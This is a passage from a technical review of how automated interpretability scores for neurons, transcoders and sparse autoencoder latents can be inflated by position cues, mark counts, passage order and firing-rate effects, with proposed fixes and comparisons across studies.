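The 0.979 relies on reconstructed marks, because the stored runs don't record which tokens were marked. Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. A wrong seed would move the marks on the non-activating passages. If those marks are placed at random instead, the rule's expected score is 0.880. That is still above the scorers' average, but the rule beats the scorer on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance (p = 0.16). The size of the drop makes sense because the non-activating passages carry 3.6 marks on average. Random marks would therefore hit the centre of a 17-token passage about a fifth of the time, and wrongly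 accepting a fifth of these passages lowers balanced accuracy by about 0.1.

The number of marks is a more reliable cue, because it doesn't depend on the seed. Within a run, every non-activating passage gets the same number of marks, which is the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up. The activating passages get fewer, since the software leaves their weakly active tokens unmarked. Chen found an average of 3.6 marks in non-activating passages and 1.9 in activating ones, although Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* description says that both kinds have the same proportion of marked tokens. A rule that rejects any passage with the run's standard number of marks, and accepts all others, scores 0.969. A real scorer doesn't know the standard number, but in Paulo and colleagues' version of the test it sees five passages at a time, so it could notice that some have more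 marks than others.

Chen also gives a limit on what any rule of this kind can score. If $P_+$ is the distribution of marks on activating passages and $P_-$ the distribution on the others, a rule $g$ that uses only the marks satisfies

$$\text{balanced accuracy}(g) \le \tfrac12\big(1+\text{TV}(P_+,P_-)\big),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If the centre carries a mark in 96% of activating passages and in none of the others, the distance is at least 0.96, and some rule can reach 0.98.

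The cue takes a different form in other test sets:

| Fuzzing test | Position rule | Count rule | Stored scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 17-token passages | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 127-token passages | 0.552 | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Delphi's current default, 32-token passages | 0.978 | 0.944 | none |

The Gemma passages aren't centred on the peak, so the centre rule barely beats guessing there, but the count rule still works. The Gemma row covers only 27 runs for 12 latents, again with rebuilt marks. Delphi no longer centres its passages by default either. But its software marks the 25th token of every non-activating passage, so the position rule in the Delphi row accepts a passage when that token has no mark.

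Detection uses no marks, so none of these rules apply to it, and the marks can't explain why the transcoder in Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose's comparison beat the SAE on detection as well as on fuzzing. But detection can have a different leak, where the test includes examples the explainer has already seen. Chen found that this was true of 10 of each latent's 50 test examples in Delphi's current code, so an explanation that just lists words from those 10 would get some credit.

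### The value of the centre token in simulation

Cropping also creates free points in simulation. Suppose a simulator ignores the explanation and predicts $c=1$ for the centre token of each passage and $c=0$ for every other token. Let $p$ be the share of all tokens that are centre tokens, $\mu$ the mean of the true activations $a$ at the centres, and $s$ their standard deviation. If the true activation is zero everywhere else, then

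$$\text{Var}(c)=p(1-p), \qquad \text{Cov}(a,c)=p\mu-p\cdot p\mu=p(1-p)\mu,$$

$$\text{Var}(a)=p(\mu^2+s^2)-p^2\mu^2=p\mu^2(1-p+k^2), \qquad k=\frac{s}{\mu}.$$

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the simulation score:

$$r=\frac{p(1-p)\mu}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\sqrt{p\mu^2(1-p+k^2)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{1-p+k^2}}.$$

In this formula, the score depends only on passage length and on $k$, the relative spread of the peak heights, not on the explanation. For 17-token passages, $p=1/17$, so $k=0.3$ gives a score of about 0.96 and $k=1$ gives about 0.70.

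Non-activating passages raise $k$ because their centres count as peaks of height zero. With 20 activating passages and 5 non-activating ones, $k$ is 0.5 even when all 20 peaks are equally high, and the score is 0.89. On the 500 GPT-2 latents, the centre prediction averaged 0.732, which is lower partly because real latents also fire on other tokens. In a separate set of 50 latents from the same SAE, the centre token had 68% of the total activation on average.

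Actual simulators scored well below this. On 49 of those 50 latents, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.386 and the centre prediction scored 0.720. Chen's main scorer, Jev, scored 0.478. Jev is a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

The formula suggests that scorers can earn more points without reading the explanation for some decomposition methods than for others, though this is an inference, since Chen didn't compare methods. If a unit fires on one token per passage and always at the same strength, the centre prediction scores a perfect 1 on its activating passages. If it fires equally on three tokens in a row, with the peak taken as the middle one, the same prediction scores only 0.54. Many SAE latents are probably close to the first case. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) remark in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained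 and Random Transformers* that a significant proportion of latents fire on a single token or a few distinct ones, so in a short passage they usually fire at only one position. A method that produces many such latents, with peaks of similar strength, could gain more from the crop than a method whose units respond to phrases or fire at very uneven strengths.

It is less clear which method fuzzing would favour. If a latent fires on exactly one token in every activating passage, the GPT-2 test puts one mark on every passage, activating or not. The centre rule then works very well, and the count rule doesn't work at all. If a unit has many weakly active tokens, the non-activating passages get noticeably more marks, and the count rule works well. The direction of any bias therefore depends on which cue the scorer uses, if it uses one.

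### Passage order in OpenAI's simulation data

The data that OpenAI released with its neuron explanations has a different problem, because it lists each neuron's five top-activating passages before the random ones. Chen took 400 GPT-2 XL neurons and predicted 1 for every token in the first five passages and 0 for every other token. These predictions scored 0.227 on average, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations, and did better than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons.

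GPT-4 can't have used this shortcut, because it never saw the order of the passages. Chen also thought of the rule after looking at the data. But the result reveals a weakness in the score itself: a predictor can do fairly well by knowing which passages are active, with no idea which tokens are. If a predictor gives every token in a passage the same value, its correlation can be at most

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{between}}}{V_{\text{total}}}},$$

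where $V_{\text{total}}$ is the variance of the true activations over all tokens, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance left after replacing each token's activation with the mean of its passage. On these neurons $\eta$ averaged 0.288.

This can distort comparisons. On the same explanations and passages, Jev scored 0.197 and GPT-4 scored 0.160. Chen split the scores into a part earned within passages and a part earned between passages, and about 0.027 of Jev's 0.037 lead came from the between-passage part. Under rank correlation, Jev had no lead (0.074, against 0.083 for GPT-4). This example compares two scorers, but a comparison of two decompositions could plausibly be distorted in a similar way if one has units whose activation is more concentrated in a few passages.

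### Do scorers take the free points?

Scorers mostly don't seem to rely on the centre mark. If the rebuilt marks are right, a scorer that followed only the centre mark would have reached about 0.98, and the real scorers were far below that. Chen also looked at the items where the centre mark and the correct answer disagree, of which there were 16 for each of three scorers. Eleven were activating passages with no mark on the centre, and the scorers accepted 9, 9 and 10 of these, a slightly higher rate than for activating passages with a marked centre. The other five were non-activating passages with a marked centre, and all three scorers rejected all five. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the scorers weren't following the centre mark.

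It is unclear whether scorers used the number of marks as a cue. They were somewhat more accurate on latents for which the count rule also did well, with rank correlations of about 0.3, but those latents may just be easier to recognise.

Paulo and colleagues had earlier given the scorer random explanations. The median fuzzing and detection scores both fell to 0.51, from around 0.75 with the real explanations, so the scorer could not have earned its usual score from the marks alone. This doesn't rule out a smaller effect. A scorer that follows its instructions will reject nearly all the passages when the explanation is unrelated to them, and will get about 0.5 whatever the marks look like. It might still rely on the marks when an explanation is vague or half right.

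Scorers trained on such data are a greater concern. Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens activate a latent in Neuronpedia's stored passages, and it scored 0.526 on latents it had not seen. The same model trained with the explanation left blank scored 0.438, or 83% as much. This second model still had the passages, so it may have learned which words tend to activate latents and where in a passage the activation usually peaks. On passages cut at random positions, the model trained with explanations scored 0.193.

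Points earned without reading the explanation would do the most damage if they changed rankings. Chen preregistered a test of whether they do with Jev, using the stored passages of 49 latents and new passages without the position cue. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.732. The stored scores correlated less with the centre prediction's scores (0.512), so by the preregistered criterion the test did not show that the cue harms the ranking. The average score fell from 0.478 on the stored passages to 0.331 on the new ones, but the new passages were also longer and included a larger share of random text.

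This is only mildly reassuring for comparisons between methods. When Chen tried the same criterion on synthetic scores, it detected harm only once the crop contributed about 60% of the score, so it would miss a partial reshuffling. All 49 latents also came from one SAE. If every latent in a dictionary loses 0.15 when the cue disappears, their order stays the same, but if another method's units lose only 0.05, the gap between the methods changes by 0.10, about the size of the transcoder's lead in fuzzing.

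### Removing the cues

The position cue is the easiest to remove. Chen cut new 64-token passages from ordinary text so that the peak could fall anywhere. Predicting the centre then scored 0.003, and predicting the best single position, chosen after the fact, scored 0.015. Jev scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with explanations from other latents, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019, so both models were using the explanations.

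Joining four stored passages into a longer one doesn't remove the position cue, because the peaks then fall at the centres of the four pieces. Predicting 1 at those centres scored 0.496, slightly more than Jev's 0.476. When activations were recomputed without the special token that normally opens a text, the first real token took a median of 84% of the SAE's activation, which would have created a new position cue. Random cropping leaves the difference between active and inactive passages in place, so Chen recommends reporting the within-passage part of a simulation score separately.

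In fuzzing, a researcher can prevent a scorer from earning points from the marks alone by copying the marks of a randomly chosen activating passage to the same positions in a non-activating one. The marks then have the same distribution in both groups, so no rule based on them alone can beat 0.5 on average. Matching only the average number of marks isn't enough. EleutherAI's original design gave every wrongly marked passage the average number, but the number in correctly marked passages varies, so a scorer could still identify some of them by counting marks. Chen derived the matched-mark design but has not built or tested it.

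Shuffled explanations are a cheap check that works with any of these tests. The logic is that of a permutation test, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends for interpretability results in general. The researcher computes the score $T_{\text{obs}}$ with the real explanations, repeats the scoring with $B$ random reassignments, and calculates

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T^{(b)}\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

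At least 19 reassignments are needed before $\hat p$ can be as low as 0.05.

This check is easy to pass, because an explanation written for another unit is usually wrong in an obvious way. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) proposes two harder checks. One randomly deletes half of the labels that mark where the concept is present, as if the explanation were too narrow. The other adds labels, as if it were too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. Correlation passes when computed on an unbiased sample, but scores computed on a mixture of top-activating and random passages fail at least one of the checks. A scorer could therefore do much worse with shuffled explanations on OpenAI's data even though its score barely distinguishes a correct explanation from one that is far too broad.

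Chen's last recommendation is to report the score of the best explanation-free rule next to every scorer's score. A comparison of decompositions needs a separate rule score for each method, because the points a scorer can earn without the explanation depend on how the method's units fire. Suppose method A scores 0.85 and method B scores 0.80, while the best rule scores 0.83 on A's test items and 0.65 on B's. A's lead could come entirely from the cues. Subtracting the rule's score from the scorer's wouldn't show whether it does, because the scorer may have ignored the cues. The researcher would have to score both methods again on passages and marks without them.

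## How firing rate and the choice of examples tilt a comparison

Even a test without shortcuts can favour one method through the choice of test passages. The same selection rule can make the test easy for a latent that fires rarely and hard for a neuron that fires often, or the reverse. This matters for the second premise, that the test treats both methods alike.

### The same score at different firing rates

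Suppose an explanation catches 90% of the passages that activate a unit and wrongly accepts 5% of the others. Its balanced accuracy is $(0.90+0.95)/2 = 0.925$, however often the unit fires. Its precision, the share of accepted passages that really activate the unit, depends heavily on the firing rate. If the unit is active on a share $\pi$ of passages, and the explanation accepts a share $r$ of those and a share $f$ of the rest, then

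$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

For 100,000 passages of ordinary text, this gives:

| | Rare latent | Common neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | 0.1% | 30% |
| Activating passages | 100 | 30,000 |
| Correctly accepted | 90 | 27,000 |
| Wrongly accepted | 4,995 | 3,500 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Precision | 2% | 89% |
| Correlation | 0.12 | 0.85 |

The neuron's explanation is about right, but the latent's is much too broad. It fits roughly 5,100 passages, and the latent fires on at most 100 of them. The explanation might be "legal text", for example, when the latent responds to one phrase in court rulings. Correcting all 4,995 false positives would raise the explanation's balanced accuracy by only 0.025.

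Oikarinen and colleagues found that this problem explains most of the failures in their checks with deleted and added labels. When they add enough labels to halve a perfect explanation's precision, balanced accuracy falls from 1 by $\pi/(2(1-\pi))$, where $\pi$ is the fraction of passages on which the unit is active. The drop is 0.056 for a unit active on 10% of passages and 0.0005 for one active on 0.1%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, falls to 0.67 in both cases. In their simulations, AUC had the same weakness as balanced accuracy, but average precision did not.

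### Balanced or natural proportions

Most detection tests set the proportion of activating passages in advance. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per latent, and *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a test with up to 64 of each. Using natural proportions would require far more scoring, since a sample with 100 passages that activate the rare latent would contain about 100,000 in total.

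Oikarinen and colleagues note that a researcher can oversample activating passages and then correct for it. One way is to measure $r$ and $f$ on a balanced test and put the unit's real firing rate into the formula above. This works better for units that fire often. If the scorer wrongly accepts none of 100 random passages, $f$ could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. With $r=0.9$, the neuron's precision is then at least 93%, but the latent's could be anywhere from 3% to 100%. The researcher would need thousands of non-activating passages to narrow that range.

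Natural proportions also introduce bias, because scorers make mistakes even when the explanation is perfect. If a scorer wrongly accepts 1% of non-activating passages this way, precision can't exceed about 9% for the latent, compared with 98% for the neuron. A ranking by F1 would then favour neurons because of the scorer's errors. Since neither mix is neutral, it would help if papers reported $r$, $f$ and the firing rate separately.

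### Top-activating or decile-spread passages

The more often a unit fires, the smaller the share of its behaviour that a fixed number of its strongest activations covers. Over 10 million tokens, a latent active on one token in 10,000 fires about 1,000 times, so its 40 strongest activations are 4% of the total. A neuron active on 30% of tokens fires 3 million times, so its top 40 are about one in 75,000 of its activations. An explanation based on those 40 could be accurate for them and wrong about nearly everything else the neuron does.

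Paulo and colleagues compared ways of choosing examples for the explainer, and tested every explanation on passages from all ten deciles of the latent's activation range. Explanations written from the top examples had a median fuzzing score of 0.73, compared with 0.77 for those written from examples spread across the range. The explanations from top examples were better at rejecting non-activating passages but missed more of the weakly activating ones. Testing only on top passages would not have revealed this weakness. Papers still differ in how they choose examples. Van der Ben and colleagues write explanations from the 10 highest-activating sentences, while the Kronecker test uses activating examples from the upper half of the range.

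The choice of examples can also change the gap between two methods. In Paulo and colleagues' comparison of transcoders with SAEs, explanations of transcoder latents stayed more accurate at low activations. Transcoders would probably have had a smaller lead if the test had used only strong activations.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an earlier warning about top examples in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They looked for meaning in the final layer of BERT, an early language model, by reading the ten sentences that most activated each neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from each of three datasets suggested a clear meaning, but the meanings contradicted one another. The sentences from the website Quora asked what a particular song meant, those from Wikipedia described historical events, often starting with a date, and those from a collection of novels had characters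 taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

Neuron 221 was not unusual, since a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four datasets. The annotators didn't know whether they were reading top-activating or randomly drawn sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of those made up of random sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the datasets, which occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, and partly to similar sentences lying close together within each region. The most extreme sentences in almost any direction therefore tend to resemble one another. Annotators also sometimes saw patterns that weren't there.

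The result for random directions is the most worrying for comparisons of decompositions, because random directions would have scored as highly as neurons on a test that used only top examples. The illusion is probably worst for units that fire often, since their top examples are such a small part of their activity, so a test like this may overstate their scores. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets, which matters for SAE latents too, because their scores can also change with the corpus. Oikarinen and colleagues add that using only top examples measures recall, so it can't show that an explanation is too broad.

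### Random or hard negatives

Random non-activating passages tend to inflate the scores of rare units because, as in the "stop" example, they rarely contain the words that would expose a vague explanation. Most SAE latents in Paulo and colleagues' study were active on less than 0.1% of the data. A harder test uses passages that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the unit.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, scored the same explanations with random negatives and with hard negatives for SAEs on eight language models. The hard negatives were passages where the latent did not fire but another latent with a similar direction did. Across 100 randomly chosen latents per SAE, the average AUC was lower with hard negatives for every model. The average drop was 0.115 when Qwen2.5-32B wrote the explanations and Mistral Small scored them. For Gemma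 2 9B, the AUC fell from 0.833 to 0.675. The Gemma SAE led the GPT-2 SAE by 0.08 on random negatives but had no lead on hard ones.

The choice also affected a comparison between two training methods. In many models, a single direction accounts for most of the variance in the activations, and standard SAEs spend latents on reconstructing it. Delisle and Tan's alternative, called bypass, removes that direction before training and adds it back to the SAE's output. They scored the 100 latents whose removal did the most damage to the model's predictions. In the five models where bypass had a clear lead on random negatives, its lead in AUC was:

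| Model | Qwen explains: random | Qwen explains: hard | Mistral explains: random | Mistral explains: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.257 | 0.222 | 0.050 | −0.010 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.171 | 0.079 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.181 | 0.146 | 0.074 | 0.077 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.189 | 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.014 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.201 | 0.120 | 0.113 | −0.004 |

When Qwen wrote the explanations and Mistral scored them, bypass kept about two thirds of its lead after hard negatives replaced random ones. With the roles reversed, it kept about a quarter on average, and none in two models. A researcher who used only the second pairing and random negatives would have reported a lead of 0.113 for bypass on Qwen-2.5-7B, which disappears with hard negatives.

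Hard negatives do not always make the comparison fairer. If they come from a latent's nearest neighbours, the test will probably be harder for a wide dictionary than for a narrow one, because a wide dictionary has more near-duplicate latents. Neurons may have no close neighbours. A better rule might be to draw negatives from one pool of text shared by all methods, choosing passages that have the same words or topic as the activating ones but do not activate the unit.

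### One sign of activation or both

SAE latents are never negative, but activations along principal components and random directions can be positive or negative. If the researcher sets negative values to zero, such a direction is still active on about half of all tokens. Almost every 32-token passage then activates it, leaving almost no non-activating passages for a detection test. Even a unit active on 10% of tokens would be inactive throughout only about 3% of such passages, if its activations were independent across tokens, and those few passages might be unusual in other ways. The researcher therefore has to set a threshold above zero, which determines the firing rate.

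Paulo and colleagues dealt with this by counting only the most active neurons on each token:

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP SAE with 262,000 latents | 0.79 | 0.79 |

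Going from 256 to 32 neurons made the average neuron fire an eighth as often but raised the scores by at most 0.03, and the SAEs still led by at least 0.14. This is fairly good evidence that firing rate doesn't fully explain the SAEs' lead, although the neurons may still have fired more often than the latents.

Neurons in Gemma and Llama can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and a neuron may respond to one thing when positive and another when negative. Thresholds don't solve this problem. Discarding the negative values leaves out what the neuron responds to when negative, while treating both signs as one unit makes one explanation cover both meanings. Splitting each neuron by sign, as Shabalin and Piotrowski do in their newer neuron results, avoids both problems.

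### An early comparison: learned dictionaries against older methods

Cunningham and colleagues made all of these choices in 2023 when they compared SAE latents with older kinds of unit. They took 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text. GPT-4 explained each unit from 5 of the 20 fragments that activated it most strongly. GPT-3.5 then simulated the unit on 5 other strongly activating fragments and 5 random ones, a total of 640 tokens.

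On this top-and-random mixture, the SAE latents scored far higher than every alternative in the early layers of Pythia-70M. By layer 4 they scored about the same as independent components, and in the final layer they scored only slightly higher than the baselines. In the MLP layers, many latents scored higher than the neurons, but many others never fired.

Cunningham and colleagues recognised that the mixture might make the task too easy, since strong fragments have large activations and random ones mostly have small ones. So they repeated the scoring with random fragments only. All the scores fell considerably, but the latents still consistently beat the baselines, again most clearly in the early layers.

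They argue that this second test probably understates the advantage of SAEs. Latents fire on fewer tokens per fragment than the baselines do, and a few of their activations are much larger than the rest. A small random sample will usually miss the large ones, so the measured correlation will tend to be too low. The argument has limits, but its point about sampling is sound. A latent active on one token in 1,000 would not fire at all in about half of all random samples of 640 tokens.

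But the same heavy tails probably help latents in the top-and-random test. Half of the test comes from a tiny, extreme part of the unit's activity, and a simulator can raise its correlation just by recognising the strong fragments, as Chen's results for OpenAI's neurons suggest. A random direction's top fragments are less extreme, so it should gain less. Oikarinen and colleagues measured the general effect of this sampling, using units whose correct concept they knew. Correlation separated correct from incorrect explanations with an average precision of 0.88 on an unbiased sample and 0.66 on a top-and-random one.

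Two other details favoured rare latents. The protocol skipped any unit whose activation varied in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments, so the rarest latents never entered the average. It also drew the "random" fragments only from those in which the unit's activation varied, so a rare latent was tested on fragments in which it fired at least once. The test could have missed an explanation that was far too broad, because it hardly ever included the ordinary text where the latent is silent.

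Cunningham and colleagues checked whether differences in firing rate made their comparison unfair. A principal component is active on one whole side of a plane through the origin, while a latent has a negative bias and fires only beyond a certain distance from such a plane. They limited the principal and independent components to the same number of active units per token as the SAE, and found that this accounted for only a small part of the SAE's lead. They also tested whether heavy-tailed latents score higher. The correlations were weak, at about 0.2 with skew and either 0.15 or 0.24 with kurtosis (their table and text disagree). But this test covered only latents, which are all fairly sparse, so it doesn't show how much heavy tails matter when latents are compared with random directions.

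The SAE's lead in the early layers is probably real, since it appeared in two tests that are likely to be biased in opposite directions, but its size is much less certain. In the later layers, where the lead over independent components was small or absent, the choice of fragments could have determined the ranking.

### When a preference for sparse units becomes a bias

One could defend this tilt by arguing that people find sparse units easier to understand, so a good score should favour them. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, offers some evidence that people do. The paper first compared the most and least stable latents after matching them on firing rate, and found no difference. The matching had put both groups in a high-frequency band where almost no latent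 was clearly interpretable. The paper then divided the latents into bands by firing rate and concentrated on the lower ones. Matching on firing rate can therefore hide a real difference.

Sparsity also has a practical benefit. A person who wants to understand one token has to read 32 descriptions if 32 latents are active, and thousands if most neurons are. But L0 already measures this benefit. If an explanation score also goes up just because units fire rarely, reporting both numbers counts the same advantage twice.

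Scoring explanations against random negatives can favor rare units even when they are no easier to understand. Suppose a unit fires on every passage about some topic and on no others, so that its explanation is perfect. If we silence it at random on 90% of those passages, it fires less often but becomes harder to understand, because nobody can say why it responds to one passage about the topic and not another. A fair score should fall sharply. Balanced accuracy falls from 1 to 0.86 if the topic appears in 30% of passages, but only to 0.995 if it appears in 1%, even though the damage is the same in both cases.

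This is a bias, because no reader would prefer the damaged unit or find it almost as clear as the original. The damage resembles feature absorption in large dictionaries. A preference for sparse units is legitimate when their explanations are also precise on ordinary text and can still distinguish passages where the unit fires from similar ones where it doesn't.

Comparing methods within bands of firing rate would show whether one method still scores higher when the units compared fire about equally often. But the methods' firing rates may hardly overlap. If nearly all of one method's units fire on less than 0.1% of passages and nearly all of the other's fire on more than 10%, reweighting the existing scores cannot separate the effect of firing rate from the effect of the method.

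## Neurons, transcoders and sparse autoencoders compared

Neurons and SAE latents are hard to test in the same way because they differ in almost everything that affects a score. Neurons are part of the original model, fire often and can have negative activations, while latents are learned in a second round of training, fire rarely and are never negative. Low scores for neurons in 2023 helped persuade researchers to switch to learned dictionaries. Several groups revisited the comparison with better tests in 2026, but most of their new results cover only neurons.

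### The case against neurons in 2023

OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 neurons were mostly poor. According to Atkinson and Feucht, scores fell in deeper layers and dropped sharply as the explained model grew. One experiment suggested that some directions could be explained better than neurons. OpenAI's team started from random directions in layer 10, had GPT-4 explain and simulate each one, and then adjusted the direction so that its activations correlated better with the simulation. After repeated rounds, the directions averaged 0.718 on a mixture of top-activating and random passages, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons.

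This comparison was uneven because the team had tuned the directions on the score itself and left the neurons as they were. SAE training doesn't use explanation scores, so later comparisons with SAEs avoid this problem. But an early blog post, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, describes another problem, which is that the learned features had a threshold and the neurons did not. Each feature has a bias, nearly always negative, followed by a ReLU, so it outputs zero on weak examples of its direction. The post therefore also tests whether neurons or random directions would score as well with the same noise removed.

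OpenAI was cautious about its own low scores because its explanations were short and covered only the text that activates a neuron. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops might indicate that the next word should start with a capital letter, which the explanation would leave out. Still, Shone and Dunlap (2026) write in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, that the poor fit of these explanations became one of the standard reasons for giving up on neurons.

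### Better descriptions of the same kind of unit

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and changed the procedure in three ways.

The first change was to separate positive from negative activations. Llama's MLPs are gated, which means that a neuron's activation is the product of two terms:

$$a_i(z)=\text{SiLU}(g_i\cdot z)\,(u_i\cdot z).$$

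Here $z$ is the MLP's input, and $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the neuron's weight vectors. The first term is the gate, where SiLU stays near zero when $g_i\cdot z$ is negative and grows when it is positive. The second term can have either sign, so the neuron can have strong positive or negative activations when the gate is large. Choi and colleagues wrote a separate description for each sign. One neuron was strongly negative on text about the Pacific Northwest and strongly positive on phrases like "east coast", which a single description could only have covered vaguely. GPT-2's nonlinearity never goes below about −0.17, so separate descriptions would have improved the 2023 scores very little.

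The second change was to write 25 descriptions and keep the one with the best score. This matters a lot for single neurons. Five sampled descriptions of one neuron, which fires on word fragments such as "ab" and "LAB", scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The average is 0.25, and a researcher who sampled only one description might have concluded that the neuron had no clear meaning.

The third change was to the simulator. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama to predict activations, and also scored the same descriptions of 100 neurons with a larger Llama that had only a prompt:

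| Descriptions by | Prompted Llama 70B | Fine-tuned Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 25 from the automated explainer | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Human expert | 0.34 | 0.55 |

Changing the simulator raised the average score by more than 0.2 on the same neurons and descriptions. Scores for the human descriptions rose nearly as much as scores for the automated ones, so the fine-tuned simulator hadn't just adapted to the explainer's phrasing. But it may have learned to predict where neurons tend to fire without using the description, as Chen's model trained on blank explanations apparently did. Choi and colleagues themselves warn that a fine-tuned simulator can learn patterns that people wouldn't understand.

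The average score in OpenAI's study was 0.151. Both new automated scores are well above that, but the explained model, the text and the explainer also changed, so the increase doesn't measure how much each change contributed.

### Neurons with one job or several

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) makes the boldest claim for the interpretability of neurons. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, started OpenAI's automated interpretability project, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

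The two figures count different things. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on how far down the activation range one looks and on what counts as one job. One neuron responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata counts these weaker responses as part of the main job. A detection scorer given the description "the Titanic" would reject a passage about steam engines, which would lower the neuron's score.

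Some of the apparent extra functions were artifacts of the tool. For example, the Titanic neuron often fires when the next word is "boat", but the tool didn't detect this because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata also opposes standardising thresholds across all neurons, preferring to trust each neuron's natural range. That is reasonable for studying one neuron, but it makes comparison with SAE latents harder because the researcher has to choose a separate threshold for every unit.

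The companion paper has more systematic tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, the experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these connections into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. An agent then wrote descriptions, and a judge model used them in three tests:

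- In detection, the judge predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, with random text as the alternative.
- In simulation, predicted activations replaced the real ones in the neuron's high-activation range. They recovered 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against a ceiling on the damage that could be restored.
- In synthesis, the judge wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

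The 95% is high, but a description that is much too broad can still score well when the negatives are random. The 73% is more like OpenAI's ablation score than a correlation, and it is relative to the ceiling. If the ceiling were 80% of the damage, the simulation would have repaired 58% of the total damage. The synthesis result is good evidence that a description identifies something that activates the neuron, but it doesn't show that the neuron is inactive on everything else.

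Tigges and colleagues included random-direction baselines in their analysis of modes. The same control matters for the detection figure, because annotators in a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns in random directions about as often as in neurons.

Allowing several modes can raise a score a great deal. Suppose a neuron has $m$ equally common modes, and its description covers one of them perfectly. The scorer accepts $1/m$ of the activating passages and rejects all the others, so

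$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac1m+1\Big).$$

This score is 0.75 for two modes and 0.625 for four. A description that lists every mode scores 1 in both cases. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that explainers struggle to capture a neuron's several concepts when they write one description in a single pass.

However, with enough modes, a researcher could describe almost any direction, including a random one. A neuron that takes four modes to describe is harder to use than a latent that takes one, even if both score 1, so researchers should report the number of modes alongside the score.

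A high score also doesn't guarantee that a neuron has a single meaning. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting neurons into subunits, reports automated scores for three neurons in a Gemma model. The highest-scoring neuron, at 0.93, responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. A researcher who relied on the score would have had no reason to split the neuron.

### What a neuron adds

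Whatever activates it, a neuron can only add a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. The MLP's output is

$$\text{MLP}(z)=\sum_i a_i(z)\,w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the output vector of neuron $i$. Shone and Dunlap used this to describe neurons by what they contribute as well as by what activates them.

Their main example is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It adds the name "John" when the model recalls the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and again when it recalls the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who saw only the activating text would find computer security and the Bible and probably call the neuron polysemantic. Its automated description, produced with Choi and colleagues' method, doesn't mention John. The gate is open only for the neuron's negative activations, so the vector it adds is $-w$, and a researcher who interpreted $w$ would have the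 wrong direction.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This answers a different question from OpenAI's, because a neuron can fire on many unrelated inputs and still pass Shone and Dunlap's test if it contributes one concept each time. The result removes one reason for calling neurons uninterpretable, but it doesn't show that anyone could predict from a short description when a neuron will fire.

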